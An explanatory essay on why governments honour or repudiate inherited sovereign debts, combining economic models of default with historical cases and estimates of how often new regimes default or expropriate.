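Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argued in *Sovereign Debt* that losing access to loans may not hurt a defaulter. Suppose a country earns 120 in good years and 80 in bad years, which alternate. It borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 21 in the next good year, so it consumes 100 in bad years and 99 in good ones. One good year, it refuses to pay the 21, deposits 20 in a foreign bank and consumes 100. The next year, a bad one, it withdraws 21 with interest included and consumes 101. If it keeps depositing 20 every good year, it can consume 1 more every year than it would by borrowing and repaying, and it never needs another loan.

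Real incomes are less predictable, so the country would want a deposit that pays out more in bad years, like an insurance policy. It would pay for this in advance, so a foreign bank would not have to trust it. Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, point out that such a government needs somebody willing to take its deposits but does not need a lender.

Bulow and Rogoff concluded that loans to small countries must depend on sanctions rather than a reputation for repayment. In a companion paper, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, the sanctions they had in mind disrupt a country's trade and finance. They thought that creditors presumably no longer invaded countries to collect debts, and that most poor countries had little property abroad for creditors to seize.

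Other economists have made several replies, most of which Tomz and Wright summarize:

- The foreign bank may be unable to guarantee that it will pay out, in which case the saver has the same problem its lenders had.
- Under some conditions, even competing banks would all refuse to deal with a defaulter.
- Leaders who expect to lose office may not want to save, because their successors would spend the money.
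- Governments have many kinds of relationship at once. Cole and Kehoe show that if bad faith towards lenders costs a government trust elsewhere, reputation can support large debts without any sanctions.

The point about insecure leaders applies to many new governments, but such leaders also have less reason to care about future credit. Tomz and Wright find that defaults and seizures of foreign firms peaked in different decades. The argument about other relationships would be stronger if governments tended to do both at the same time.

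The evidence that creditors impose sanctions is also mixed. One study found that trade falls after a default, but another found that the fall was unrelated to which countries held the debt. Sanctions are more plausible when the lender is a government.

### What lenders infer from a refusal

Lenders may also avoid a defaulter simply because they expect to lose their money. They need not act together or want to punish anyone. Michael Tomz developed this explanation in a 2007 book covering three centuries of government borrowing. He argued that investors cannot see how much a government values its reputation, so they compare its behavior with what they would expect in its circumstances. He calls governments stalwarts if they pay even in hard times, fair-weathers if they pay only when it is easy, and lemons if they may default even in good times.

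A default during a depression does limited damage to a government's reputation, since many governments would have done the same. A default during a boom does much more damage, and a government that pays through a depression can greatly improve its reputation. A new government has little or no record, so investors learn more from its first decisions about inherited debts than they would from the same decisions by an established government.

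Interest rates provide some support for this. Fourakis (2022) cites two studies which found that emerging-market governments that had recently restructured their debts paid significantly higher rates than those that had not, even after allowing for economic and political conditions. Reputation may not explain the whole difference, and a lower rate benefits only a government that wants to borrow.

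### Settling a predecessor's debts as a signal

If lenders shut out defaulters permanently, a new government would gain nothing by paying a debt on which its predecessor had defaulted. *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt* (Cole, Dow and English, 1989) explains why it might pay. In their model, governments are either stable or unstable, and both kinds care about the country only while they hold office. An unstable government expects to fall soon, so it borrows as much as it can and defaults. Lenders cannot see which kind is in power, and after a default they assume it is unstable. A stable government that then takes over therefore cannot borrow either.

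It can prove itself by paying part of the old debt, provided that an unstable government would not find it worthwhile to pay the same amount. Suppose that borrowing as much as possible and then defaulting is worth 40, and honest borrowing is worth 12 a year. A government has to pay now and can borrow only from next year. (These figures ignore interest and count every unit of money equally.)

- An unstable government with an even chance of surviving until next year would pay up to 20 for the chance to borrow and default.
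- A stable government with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year values honest borrowing at 108, and would pay up to that much to regain access.

A payment just above 20 therefore convinces lenders that the government is stable. They also need to know that a stable government will not repeatedly default and settle. With these numbers, a stable government does slightly better by repaying.

Cole and colleagues argue that lenders should accept the smallest payment that an unstable government would refuse to make. That amount does not grow while the debt goes unpaid, so the new government would repay part of the original loan but not decades of interest. Most of the defaulters they studied made some payment before they could borrow again. Peru, for example, stopped paying in 1826, settled in 1849 and borrowed again in 1853.

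However, such settlements do not prove that lenders were looking for a signal. Old creditors can sometimes keep a government's new bonds off the market until it settles with them, whatever lenders think of its character. This seems to fit the 1986 Soviet settlement with Britain better, since the Soviet government sacrificed little by giving up accounts that had long been frozen.

The model also assumes that lenders cannot tell when one kind of government replaces another. After a revolution, lenders know that the rulers have changed, but they may still not know whether the new ones will pay.

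### The refusal condition

Tomz and Wright put everything a government gains from honouring its promises into a single number, *P*. This includes future loans, trade and friendly relations with creditor countries. The government compares two outcomes. If it refuses, it keeps all its output but loses *P*. If it pays, it has less to spend but keeps *P*. It refuses when

U(y) > U(y − b) + P

where *y* is the country's output, *b* is the payment due, and *U* is *utility*, a measure of how much the government values having a given amount to spend.

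Economists often use the natural logarithm, written ln, for *U*. With logarithmic utility, doubling the amount available always adds the same utility, so an extra unit matters less to a rich country than to a poor one. The condition for refusing becomes

ln(y / (y − b)) > P

If output is 100 and the payment is 20, the left side is ln(100/80), or 0.22, and the government pays if *P* is at least that much. If output falls to 60, the left side rises to ln(60/40), or 0.41, so *P* has to be higher for the government to pay. The same payment now takes a third of output instead of a fifth. This is why models of fixed debts generally predict defaults in bad times.

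*P* depends heavily on how long the government expects to last. Suppose good relations let the country consume 3 per cent more each year, starting next year. With logarithmic utility, this is worth about 0.03 a year. If the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year and cares only about its time in office, *P* is about 0.27. It would pay 20 out of 100, but not 20 out of 60. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving each year, *P* is about 0.03 and it would refuse in both cases.

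Nobody can measure *P* this exactly for a real government, so the condition is more useful for working out which changes raise the chance of a refusal than for predicting whether a particular government will pay.

### Promised shares of output

A government that has promised a share *s* of its output, instead of a fixed sum, refuses to pay when U(y) > U((1 − s)y) + P. With logarithmic utility this simplifies to −ln(1 − s) > P, which does not depend on output. The gain from refusing a 10 per cent share is 0.105 whether the country is poor or rich. When output doubles, the share contains twice as many units, but each unit is worth half as much to the government.

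The result changes if the value of extra wealth falls faster or more slowly than this. The table shows the gain from refusing as output rises a hundredfold. The scale of utility differs between formulas, so the figures can be compared within a row but not always between rows.

| Promise | Utility of having *c* to spend | Output 1 | Output 10 | Output 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment of 0.1 | ln *c* | 0.105 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
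| 10 per cent share | ln *c* | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 10 per cent share | −1/*c* (value of extra wealth falls faster) | 0.111 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 10 per cent share | 2√*c* (value of extra wealth falls more slowly) | 0.103 | 0.325 | 1.026 |

A fixed debt becomes trivial as a country grows richer, but a debt set as a share of its wealth becomes easier to pay only if the value of extra wealth falls faster than it does with logarithmic utility. If that value falls more slowly, growing richer makes the government more likely to refuse to pay.

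Tomz and Wright apply the same reasoning to foreign investors' shares in local firms. Some leaders would seize them out of desperation in a slump, and others out of opportunism in a boom. Seizures were most common in the 1970s, when many commodity exporters were doing well. This is some evidence of opportunism, although the wave of seizures began before commodity prices soared.

The table leaves *P* the same at every level of output, but a rich country may also have less to gain from good relations in proportion to its consumption. Suppose good relations are worth a fixed 3 a year instead of 3 per cent of consumption. For the government with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, *P* is still 0.27 when output is 100, and it would pay either a debt of 20 or a 10 per cent share. When output reaches 1,000, *P* falls to about 0.027. The government would still pay the debt of 20, because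 refusing would gain it only 0.020, but it would refuse the 10 per cent share, which is now 100, because refusing would still gain it 0.105.

With logarithmic utility, the largest share a government will pay is 1 − e^(−P), which is a little under a quarter if *P* is 0.27 and about 3 per cent if *P* is 0.03. If the beneficiaries have nothing to withhold and the ruler does not care about them, *P* is close to zero and the government refuses to pay any share. The intended recipients of an AI sharing pledge could easily be in this position, unless someone with something to withhold, such as a major trading partner, acts on their behalf.

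### Motives the models leave out

Governments have other reasons for paying or refusing, and most of them can be added to the condition. For the debt of 20 out of 100, *P* had to reach 0.22.

Economists have often treated law as irrelevant to this choice. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* notes that they have not always appreciated how far the law has moved from absolute immunity. If a government expects its creditors to seize property worth 5 after a refusal, it would keep 95 instead of 100, and *P* would have to reach only 0.17. Officials may also obey the law even without a threat of seizure, which would raise *P*.

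The standard model treats the country as a single person who owes money to foreigners. But a country's own citizens may hold some of the debt, and what the government pays them stays in the country. If they hold half, paying costs the country only 10, and *P* has to reach about 0.11. Tomz and Wright cite an argument that domestic ownership can protect foreign holders too, because they can sell their bonds to local buyers whom the government would not want to hurt. This protection depends on who the buyers are. The Bolsheviks gave small savers some protection and wealthy bondholders none.

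Ideology can make refusing to pay attractive in itself. A revolutionary government may win support by defying foreign bankers, and nationalists may welcome the seizure of a foreign-owned oilfield. This gain belongs on the left side of the condition, with the output the government keeps. If it is larger than *P*, the government will refuse even a tiny payment. Cutting the debt would then achieve little, though it might well persuade a government that was only short of money to pay.

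Some leaders think it wrong to break a promise, even one they did not make. This belief adds to *P*, and if they would never refuse to pay, the calculation does not apply to them. Outsiders may find it hard to identify such leaders. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018) models a country whose government switches, unseen by lenders, between a type that cannot default and a type that defaults when it gains by doing so. The second type imitates the first, so a record of payment does not prove a moral commitment. The sincerity of those who made a promise adds nothing to *P* after they leave office, unless their successors share it.

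## New governments that chose to pay old debts

New governments sometimes agree to pay an inherited debt even when they have good arguments for refusing it. The United States in 1790, France after Napoleon, West Germany in 1953 and South Africa after 1994 all did so, though none simply paid what the old contracts required.

### The United States, 1790

The United States opened its Treasury in September 1789 under a new constitution. The previous Congress had no power to tax and had stopped paying most of what it had borrowed to fight Britain. Alexander Hamilton, the first treasury secretary, put the debt at $54.1 million in his *Report on Public Credit* of January 1790, including $11.7 million owed abroad. He thought the states owed about $25 million more. Sylla (2010) estimates in *Financial Foundations* that these debts together equaled about 40 per cent of a year's output. The new government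 had collected $162,200 in customs duties by the end of 1789.

Earlier debts remained valid under the US Constitution, so the main argument was over which creditors deserved full payment. Many soldiers and suppliers had sold their certificates cheaply to speculators. Some Americans wanted to pay the speculators only what they had spent, and perhaps give the difference to the original holders. Hamilton replied that the government had promised to pay whoever held the certificates. He argued that nobody would pay much for government bonds if the government started asking how people had acquired them.

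Hamilton wanted the United States to be able to borrow in the next war. He had been George Washington's aide in the Revolutionary War, when the army nearly fell apart because it could not buy supplies on credit. He also persuaded Congress to take over the states' debts, partly to stop the states and the federal government from competing for the same taxes. Southern congressmen resisted until he agreed to help move the capital to the Potomac.

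*Alexander Hamilton's Market Based Debt Reduction Plan* (Garber 1991) shows that most creditors got much less than the full payment Hamilton is remembered for insisting on. For every $100 of principal, domestic creditors received $66.67 in bonds that paid 6 per cent immediately and $33.33 in bonds that paid nothing until 1800. For their unpaid interest, they received bonds that paid 3 per cent. The whole package was worth about 49 cents for each dollar owed in November 1790 and 63 cents by January. The exchange was voluntary, but Congress promised holders who refused it interest for only one year. By the end of 1794, creditors had exchanged 98 per cent of the domestic debt.

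Foreign creditors did better. The Americans had paid the Dutch throughout, and France recovered about 80 per cent of the silver value of its loans. It lost the rest mainly because the Americans paid late, in a French currency that was rapidly losing value.

The new 6 per cent bonds sold for about $69 in November 1790, a yield of 8.7 per cent, and for $102 in August 1791, a yield of 5.9 per cent. In Amsterdam, fees and bonuses had raised the cost of a 1784 loan to 6.65 per cent. By February 1791, Hamilton's agent there thought new 5 per cent bonds would sell at face value.

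Hamilton was also lucky. Interest took 87 per cent of tax revenue in 1792, and his plan worked because trade grew quickly and customs revenue grew with it. Payne (2023), in *Costs of Financing US Federal Debt Under a Gold Standard*, finds that investors typically demanded a risk premium on American debt until 1905. But Hamilton's successors kept to his policy even during the War of 1812, when the Treasury went on sending interest to British bondholders while British ships blockaded the coast.

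### France after Napoleon

Louis XVIII, who took the French throne in 1814, regarded Napoleon as a usurper and could have refused to pay Napoleon's bills. His finance minister, Baron Louis, put the arrears at 759 million francs, much of it owed to army suppliers. The king's new constitution nevertheless guaranteed the public debt, and Baron Louis offered the suppliers short-term bonds at 8 per cent.

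After Napoleon returned in March 1815 and lost at Waterloo in June, the Allies charged France for the war. Louis XVIII had not fought it, but his government had to pay. Hinrichsen (2023), in *Napoleonic Wars Reparations*, puts the cost at just under 2 billion francs over five years, about a quarter of French output in 1815. The government's revenue in 1816 was about 700 million. The bill included an indemnity of 700 million francs, upkeep of foreign troops and claims of private creditors. France eventually paid 1,893 million, according to the research project *Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies*. By most measures these are the largest reparations any country has fully paid, according to White (2001), in *Making the French pay*.

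Refusing to pay the Allies would have been dangerous because 150,000 of their troops were occupying north-eastern France, according to History News Network. Napoleon's suppliers had no army to enforce their claims. The royalists who won the elections of August 1815 tried to pay them less by using government bonds counted at face value, although the bonds were selling for only about 60 per cent of that. The two sides compromised on certificates that the state would redeem some years later.

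France borrowed from the London bank Barings and its Amsterdam partner, Hope, to pay the Allies. The first loan, in 1817, brought in little more than half the face value of the bonds, so France was paying over 9 per cent. The terms soon improved. Oosterlinck, Ureche-Rangau and Vaslin (2013), in *Waterloo*, find that French debt tripled between 1815 and 1825, while the extra interest France paid compared with Britain fell from more than 4 percentage points to about 1. This happened even though investors still remembered a partial default in 1797.

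The Allied troops left in November 1818, two years early, and White concludes that payment allowed France to rejoin the great powers as an equal. It is harder to say how much the king's treatment of Napoleon's suppliers helped lower France's borrowing costs. Peace and the end of the occupation would have reassured lenders anyway, and the Duke of Wellington, who commanded the occupying army, supported the Barings loans.

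### West Germany, 1953

In March 1951 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer confirmed in a letter to the Allies that West Germany was liable for the German Reich's pre-war foreign debts. He had good grounds to argue that West Germany was not the borrower, since the Reich had lost about a quarter of its territory and the Allies had occupied and divided the rest. He accepted the debts because he wanted full sovereignty and German firms needed foreign credit to trade. In return, the Allies relaxed their control over West German affairs.

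The German debts came to about 30 billion marks. A little under half was pre-war, largely bonds from the 1920s on which the Nazi government had stopped paying. The rest was mostly owed for American aid after 1945. In February 1953 West Germany and its creditors signed the London Debt Agreement, which cut the total roughly in half.

The American government gave up the most, reducing its claim for post-war aid from about $3.2 billion to $1.2 billion on condition that Germany also reached a fair settlement with its pre-war creditors. Those creditors mostly kept their principal but accepted less interest. American holders of the 1924 Dawes loan, for example, received 5.5 per cent instead of 7.

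The negotiators wanted to avoid repeating the 1920s, when Germany had borrowed abroad to pay its foreign obligations. The agreement was therefore based on the principle that Germany would pay out of its foreign earnings and draw on its reserves only temporarily. This gave creditor countries a reason to buy German goods. If Germany had difficulty paying, the parties would consult.

Payments under the agreement began at 567 million marks a year, about 3 per cent of the 18.5 billion marks of goods that West Germany exported in 1953. They rose to 765 million in 1958, but exports had doubled by then, so the share fell to about 2 per cent. Campaigners for debt relief often say that the agreement capped payments at 3 per cent of exports, but that figure seems to be the share Germany paid at first, not a legal limit.

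The agreement also postponed two kinds of claim:

- *Interest from 1945 to 1952* on some of the pre-war loans would fall due only if Germany reunited. It did so in October 1990, and the government issued new bonds for the arrears and made the last payment on them in October 2010.
- *Claims arising from the Second World War* by countries that Germany had fought or occupied would wait for a final settlement of reparations. Germany maintains that the treaty on reunification closed the question. Greece disagrees, and a committee of its parliament has put the Greek claim at almost €290 billion.

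The second postponement was probably worth more to West Germany than the reduction. Bondholders got a settlement within eight years of the war's end, while many victims of the occupation waited decades and received little or nothing.

West Germany regained sovereignty in most matters in 1955, and by 1961 it was repaying the American government ahead of schedule. Its later borrowing costs are poor evidence about the agreement, because large export surpluses soon made the country a lender.

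### South Africa after 1994

In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew their short-term loans to South Africa, and the apartheid government froze repayment of about $14 billion. In September 1993, months before the first election open to all races, South Africa agreed to repay the remaining $5 billion or so by 2001. The African National Congress (ANC), which was about to take power, accepted the agreement. It also inherited the central government's own debt, but more than nine-tenths of it was owed to South Africans.

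South Africa had an unusually strong case for repudiating its apartheid-era debt. Jubilee 2000 campaigners argued that the black majority had never consented to the loans, which had helped pay for the police and army that repressed them. Lenders could hardly claim ignorance, since the United Nations had condemned apartheid for decades. By the late 1990s, interest took up about a fifth of the national budget, and the campaigners wanted that money spent on housing and schools.

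South Africa's ANC government argued that it owed too little abroad for repudiation to save much, and that refusing to pay would frighten off investors it badly needed. Its largest domestic creditor was the pension fund for state employees, so cancelling the domestic debt would have hurt nurses and teachers as well as banks.

The campaigners replied to the point about pensions that a new government could have gone back to paying them out of current taxes and cancelled much of what it owed the pension fund. In its last years the apartheid government had built up the fund's reserves, partly to protect white officials, and had borrowed heavily to do it. Cancelling the debt would have saved interest, but state employees would then have had to trust later governments to pay their pensions.

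In December 1994 South Africa sold $750 million of five-year bonds at about 1.9 percentage points above the American government's rate. A decade earlier, banks had refused even to renew its short-term loans. The end of apartheid and sanctions would have improved its terms in any case. Nelson Mandela's government was more generous as a creditor, cancelling what Namibia owed South Africa from the years of South African rule.

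### What the payers wanted

| Government | Main argument for refusing | What creditors received | What the government wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1790 | Speculators had bought the debt cheaply | Bonds worth 49 to 63 cents per dollar of domestic debt; more on foreign loans | Credit for future wars and a stronger union |
| France, 1814–18 | A usurper had run up the bills | The Allies in full; suppliers late | An end to the occupation, and equal standing |
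| West Germany, 1953 | The Reich had been broken up | About half, over several decades | Sovereignty and trade credit |
| South Africa, 1994 | Apartheid loans were odious | Payment on the terms agreed in 1993 | Foreign investment and secure pensions |

All four governments needed something from outsiders that they would have risked losing by refusing to pay. France and West Germany most urgently needed to get foreign armies or officials out of their affairs, and credit came second. South Africa is a partial exception, because most of its creditors were its own citizens.

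Except in South Africa, the creditors also accepted less money or a long delay. So a new government that says it will honour old debts may still intend to reduce them. Russia took on other republics' shares of the Soviet debt in the 1990s and later obtained reductions too.

### Lienau's argument

The legal scholar Odette Lienau argues that governments pay their predecessors' debts because of a rule with a particular history, and that credit markets could work without it. In *It's time we reconsidered the principle that states must always repay their sovereign debt* (2014), a summary of her book on the subject, she argues that sensible lenders can react to a refusal in different ways. A lender might reasonably decide that a government that disowns a tyrant's loans will repay its own.

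Her main evidence comes from the years after the First World War. Letters between banks and governments show that some newer American banks were interested in lending to the Soviet government despite its repudiation, because they wanted to take business from established European rivals. She also cites the Costa Rica case, in which Taft rejected the Royal Bank's claim in 1923.

Lienau thinks the rule became stricter after 1945, when the World Bank became a leading lender and insisted on repayment. In the 1970s private banks began lending in large groups, which made it harder for a single bank to deal with a government that had refused to pay the others. When many debtors ran into trouble in the 1980s, the banks worked with the IMF and the US Treasury on a common approach. By the 1990s even revolutionary governments in Nicaragua and Iran had acknowledged their predecessors' debts. New Books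 Network's *Rethinking Sovereign Debt* quotes her as saying that, as a result, a people may see its fallen rulers prosecuted for crimes against it and still have to repay the loans those rulers took out.

The American and French cases complicate the later part of this history because, more than a century before the World Bank existed, Hamilton and Baron Louis both thought a new government had to honour old debts. But politicians in both countries openly argued over which creditors deserved full payment, which supports Lienau's view that the rule has never been purely a matter of market necessity.

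West Germany fits her account better, since the American government set many of the terms and used its own claims to get private bondholders paid. South Africa fits it in part, because the ANC feared how foreign investors would react, but its worry about pensions had nothing to do with international lenders.

Lienau's use of Costa Rica is weaker because the Tinoco award is a poor precedent for refusing odious debts. Opinio Juris' *Commentary on “Who is the Sovereign in Sovereign Debt?” by Odette Lienau* (2008) also argues that the award is a poor precedent.

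In *Recensione del Volume*, a review of her book, the economist Alessandro Missale sympathizes with cancelling odious debts but doubts that refusing to pay them does the borrower little harm. American banks may have been willing to lend to the Soviets, but the American government stopped them, and a borrower goes without the loan in either case. He also suggests that Nicaragua's revolutionaries negotiated in 1979 because they had seen how Cuba suffered after repudiating its debts. Iraq negotiated a reduction of almost 90 per cent, probably more than it would have saved by repudiating selected loans.

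The cost of an ordinary default is easier to measure. Catão and Mano (2015) compared 68 countries' borrowing costs after allowing for their economic condition. Between 1970 and 2011, countries paid about 4 percentage points extra on new loans just after settling a default, and about 2 points extra five years later. For a country with privately held debts of half its annual output, 4 points would eventually cost 2 per cent of output a year. Earlier studies found smaller or shorter-lived penalties. None of these figures separates governments that refused a predecessor's debts on principle from other defaulters, so Lienau could still be right that some lenders would treat them more leniently.

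She makes a good case that lenders can tolerate a refusal to pay if they are competing for business and their own governments do not interfere, but a new government cannot count on either condition.

### Syria, Bangladesh and Venezuela

Three recent changes of power show how far statements about old debts can differ from payments.

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in Syria in December 2024. Iran had lent his government $30 billion to $50 billion, by most estimates. That month an Iranian spokesman said that Syria's obligations would pass to its new rulers under the principle of state succession. That principle does not apply when only the government changes, but the ordinary continuity rule leads to the same conclusion. The first old debt to be settled was the $15.5 million that Syria owed the World Bank, which Saudi Arabia and Qatar paid in May 2025. The payment made Syria eligible for new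 aid, and the bank approved a $146 million grant for electricity the next month. The new government gained from this settlement without paying the debt itself, while Iran could offer no comparable benefit in return for repayment.

Protesters in Bangladesh drove out Sheikh Hasina in August 2024, and the interim government that followed inherited about $3.2 billion in unpaid power and fuel bills. Its officials criticized Hasina's contract with the Indian company Adani as overpriced and began reviewing it. Adani cut its electricity supply by about half that autumn because of the arrears. Bangladesh, which was relying on an IMF loan programme at the time, continued to dispute the terms but paid Adani $437 million in June 2025.

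American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Venezuela had been in default on its bonds since 2017, and common estimates put its foreign debts, including awards such as Crystallex's, at $150 billion to $170 billion. The bonds rose sharply in the first days of trading after Maduro's capture, before bondholders had received any money. Like the buyers of Tsarist bonds in Paris, investors were betting on future events, in this case a settlement and an end to American sanctions.

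### Why known payers are a biased sample

The four main cases all come from a list of governments already known to have paid, so they cannot show what makes a government pay. Suppose 20 new governments inherit disputed debts, all 20 need loans, and 10 pay the debts. Someone who studies only those 10 may conclude that they paid because they needed loans, even though the 10 that refused needed loans too.

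The Soviet government badly needed foreign credit in the 1920s but would not acknowledge the Tsar's debts on terms its creditors would accept. David Gill's *Review essay* finds that Soviet policymakers explained the decision more in terms of political principle than cost. A need for outside help may make payment more likely, but does not guarantee it.

Lienau's study has a related limitation. Her two most detailed cases are governments that refused to pay, and Gill notes that she did not set out to compare regimes to find out why some repudiate debts while others in the same period do not.

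The two Germanys make a better comparison, because both inherited from the same Reich. East Germany called itself a new state and took no responsibility for the Reich's foreign bonds. West Germany wanted American protection and Western trade, while East Germany depended on the Soviet Union, which had no interest in seeing Wall Street repaid. This supports the idea that a government's choice depends on whose help it needs. However, the two also differed in ideology and wealth, so this comparison alone cannot prove it.

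The governments best known for paying old debts can also make payment look more rewarding than it usually is. The United States and West Germany grew quickly after their settlements, which made the remaining debts easy to carry and the decisions look wise. A government that paid and then stagnated would be less likely to be cited as an example, even if it had faced the same decision with the same information.

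## Estimating how often new regimes default or expropriate

Estimating how likely a new government is to refuse an old obligation requires counting the governments that paid as well as those that refused. Economists and political scientists have made several such counts, mostly of defaults and of seizures of foreign firms. Their estimates differ, partly because they use different denominators.

### What to divide by

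*Sovereign Defaults and Political Regime Transitions* (Adam and Karanatsis, 2016) lists 154 defaults in data from 1800 to 2004. Its main sample covers 84 countries and 4,538 country-years (one country observed for one year). These figures suggest a default rate of roughly 3 per cent a year. The sample leaves out countries that never became more autocratic, so the rate for all countries may be lower.

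The rate is much higher in another sample, of 36 countries, where elected leaders defaulted 57 times in 689 years of democracy between 1975 and 2005. That is about 8 per cent a year, or about one default for every three elections, but the sample includes only countries where an elected leader defaulted at least once. In Tomz and Wright's list, 95 of 162 countries (59 per cent) defaulted on private foreign lenders at some point between 1929 and 2004. These figures are consistent with one another, but a lender worried about next year should use an annual rate.

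None of them is specifically about new governments. The invented figures below show how the rate might change as the group narrows, with each group part of the one above it.

| Group | Cases | Defaults that year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All country-years | 5,000 | 150 | 3 per cent |
| Years with a change of leader | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5 per cent |
| Years with an irregular change | 200 | 20 | 10 per cent |
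| Years with a social revolution | 10 | 4 | 40 per cent |

A *social revolution* replaces the rulers and also transforms property and class relations. The last row, which someone facing a revolution would naturally use, rests on very few cases. Among five famous revolutions, those in Russia, China and Cuba led to repudiation, while the new governments in Nicaragua and Iran eventually acknowledged the old debts. The repudiation rate is therefore 60 per cent, but adding one more country that paid would reduce it to 50. The list is also biased, because some revolutions are famous partly for their treatment of foreign creditors.

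The estimate depends just as much on what counts as a refusal. Researchers mostly count defaults, including loans rescheduled on worse terms for the lender, rather than repudiations. Sharman (2024), in *Autocratic Succession and Access to Foreign Finance*, cites an argument that an autocracy's incentives to default depend on how urban its population is and how much food it imports. A ruler who stops paying bondholders to feed the capital has not necessarily repudiated the debt. Default rates therefore greatly overstate how often governments disown debts, although they are the right figures for a creditor who cares only about being paid on time.

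### Leaders who take office irregularly

Shea and Poast (2020), in *Leaders and Default*, found that an irregular leadership change raised the odds of a new default by more than 300 per cent in data from 1875 to 2015. The result held up in several versions of their statistical model. One reason they suggest is that leaders who take power irregularly are more likely to lose office soon. Another is that the confusion surrounding an irregular change makes it harder for lenders to tell who is responsible for a default, which limits the damage to the new leader's reputation.

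One summary of Shea and Poast has a headline saying that irregular leaders "triple the risk", which is misleading in two ways. An increase of 300 per cent makes something four times as large. And the finding is about odds, which are not the same as risk. The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If the chance of default is *p* and the odds rise *k*-fold, the new chance is

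kp / (1 − p + kp)

If a country has a 3 per cent chance of starting a default in an ordinary year, the odds are 3 to 97, or 0.031. Multiplying the odds by four gives 0.124, and converting back to a probability gives 11 per cent.

| Chance in an ordinary year | Odds tripled | Odds quadrupled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 2.9 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 8.5 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 25 per cent | 31 per cent |
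| 30 per cent | 56 per cent | 63 per cent |

Quadrupling the odds of default almost quadruples the risk for a country that rarely defaults, but only about doubles it for a country already near default. If the starting risk is 3 per cent, eight in nine irregular leaders would still avoid a new default that year.

Balima (2020), in *Coups d'état and the cost of debt*, looked only at coups, using monthly data on 134 countries from 1990 to 2014. To compare similar countries, he gave more weight to the coup-free months that most resembled the months with coups. Coups still made default more likely and borrowing more expensive. According to Sharman, they nearly doubled the probability of default in autocracies, which would raise 3 per cent to almost 6. The two studies cover different periods and different kinds of change, so neither refutes the other. For a country that starts at 3 per cent, a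 reasonable first guess is 6 to 11 per cent.

### Whether the change of leader causes the default

*Do Political Changes Trigger Debt Default? And Do Defaults Lead to Political Changes?*, a 2005 paper by the economists Michael Bordo and Kim Oosterlinck, covers the decades before 1914. Anyone using these statistics has to ask both questions in the title, because a default can also bring down a regime.

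Adam and Karanatsis studied whether countries shifted towards autocracy after defaults. They counted a fall of three points within three years, on a democracy scale from −10 to +10, as a shift, so a country could make one and still be a democracy. The chance of a shift was 3.13 per cent in calm periods and 5.05 per cent within two years of a default. After allowing for income, growth, war and the country's political history, they found that a recent default multiplied the odds of a shift by about 2.3.

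Ecuador is one of their examples. It defaulted in 1999, and in January 2000 junior officers and indigenous protesters drove out its president, Jamil Mahuad. His successor came to office irregularly, with the country already in default. Shea and Poast count only new defaults, so they would not attribute this one to the successor. But a government about to run out of money sometimes falls before it misses a payment, and the default is then recorded under the next leader.

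Weak institutions can also produce both coups and defaults. In the IMF study *Political Fragility*, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) find that coups are more likely in fragile states with poor economic policies. Their model gave a high probability to most of the coups from 2020 to 2023. Eden and colleagues find that defaults are also more likely where policy is weak, so some of the extra defaults after coups would probably have happened anyway. Balima's method was meant to remove this problem, which may be one reason his estimate is smaller.

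This matters less to a creditor who only wants a forecast, since a coup is a warning sign whether or not it causes the default. But if the creditor's starting estimate is already high because the country is fragile, multiplying the odds by four may overstate the risk by counting that fragility twice.

Selection by lenders works in the opposite direction. In *War and Default*, Shea and Poast (2018) found that defaults are not common after wars. They argue that states likely to default cannot borrow enough to fight one. Something similar may happen with coups. Sharman found that autocracies in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2016 were more likely to issue bonds if their constitutions said how to replace a dead leader. Countries at greater risk of a violent struggle for power therefore probably had fewer bonds to default on. Because measured default rates cover only governments that someone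 was willing to lend to, they may understate how often governments break promises that no lender had to approve, such as a pledge of aid.

### Elections and changes of supporters

Ordinary elections seem to make little difference to the risk of default. In the 36 democracies with 57 defaults, newly elected leaders defaulted in 13 per cent of the first quarters of their terms, and in 8, 6 and 9 per cent of the second, third and fourth quarters. Re-elected leaders defaulted in 10 or 11 per cent of every quarter. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

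Of the 57 defaults, 24 came when growth was above its trend. These were spread fairly evenly over terms of office, with eight in the first quarter and seven in the last. If some politicians were simply untrustworthy, these defaults might have clustered soon after they won office. Leaders who defaulted were slightly more likely to be re-elected, so voters did not obviously punish default, but we cannot conclude from the data that defaulting helped them.

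Who supports a new leader may matter more than the change of leader itself. In a 2009 study of military alliances, the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that a state was more likely to break an alliance after power passed to a leader who relied on different groups in society. A change of leader without a change of supporters had much less effect, and democracies were less affected than other states. Alliances differ from debts, and breaking one may not hurt a government until war comes. But the finding helps distinguish between coups that look alike, because a general who replaces another general and keeps the same backers has less reason to disown old promises than one who brings new groups to power.

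But democracies do not always keep their foreign policies steady. *Same as the Old Boss?* (Wu et al., 2020) links voting out an administration to real changes in policy and a higher risk of international conflict.

Share prices also suggest that investors pay attention to who is replacing whom. Prices fell by about 2 per cent on average after 13 coups, but rose by about 4 per cent after 15 forced resignations. Venezuelan share prices rose by about 10 per cent when a coup briefly removed Hugo Chávez in April 2002, and fell by about as much when he returned. These prices reflect what investors expected local companies to earn, which is only indirectly related to whether a government will pay its debts.

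### Countries that default and countries that seize

Over the long run, the same countries often both default on creditors and expropriate foreign firms, but seldom at the same time. The country lists in Tomz and Wright, for 1929 to 2004, divide as follows.

| | Never expropriated | Expropriated at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Never defaulted | 53 countries | 14 countries |
| Defaulted at least once | 35 countries | 60 countries |

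Nearly 70 per cent of countries either defaulted and seized foreign property or did neither. If default and expropriation were unrelated, the figure would be about half. Of the countries that defaulted, 63 per cent also seized foreign property at some point, compared with 21 per cent of those that never defaulted.

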